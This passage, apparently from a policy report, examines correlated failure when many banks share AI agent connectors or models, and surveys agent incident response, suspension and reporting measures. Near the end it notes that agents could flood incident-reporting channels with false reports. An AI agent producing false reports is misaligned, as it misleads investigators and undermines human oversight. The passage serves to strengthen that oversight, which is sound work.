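Common standards make oversight easier, but they can also spread a flaw to many users at once. Suppose 100 banks write their own agent connections, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. On average one bank has a flaw, and there is almost no chance that all of them do. If they all use the same code, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the average is still one bank, but either none of them has the flaw or all 100 do. A financial system that can cope with one bank's failure may not be able to cope with all 100 failing together.

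MCP downloads are already concentrated on a few popular servers. Which users a flaw would affect depends on whether it is in the protocol's design, a popular kit or a single server, so the number of MCP downloads alone can't show how widely it would spread. Stein points out that models carry a similar risk, because a faulty update to a widely used model would reach every agent built on it.

When banks share code, more people inspect it, and one correction can protect everyone who installs it. If each of 100 banks had a 5% chance of a serious flaw in its own code, an average of five would be affected, compared with an average of one if they shared code. Sharing would then reduce the average number of failures but make a simultaneous failure more likely. Banks can reduce that risk by keeping payment limits in their own systems, where a faulty connector can't change them, and by making sure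 they can suspend agents while people continue to use their accounts.

Recovery is one of the less developed parts of agent oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, such as keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but that its frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what government buyers require.

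None of this lets officials see an agent running on a private computer. Chan and colleagues propose that the people and agents who deal with such an agent report incidents, because AI companies and cloud providers may be unable to observe it. Whoever receives the reports would have to filter out false ones, which agents could produce in large numbers. If the agent had no identifier, even an accurate report might not lead investigators to the agent's owner.
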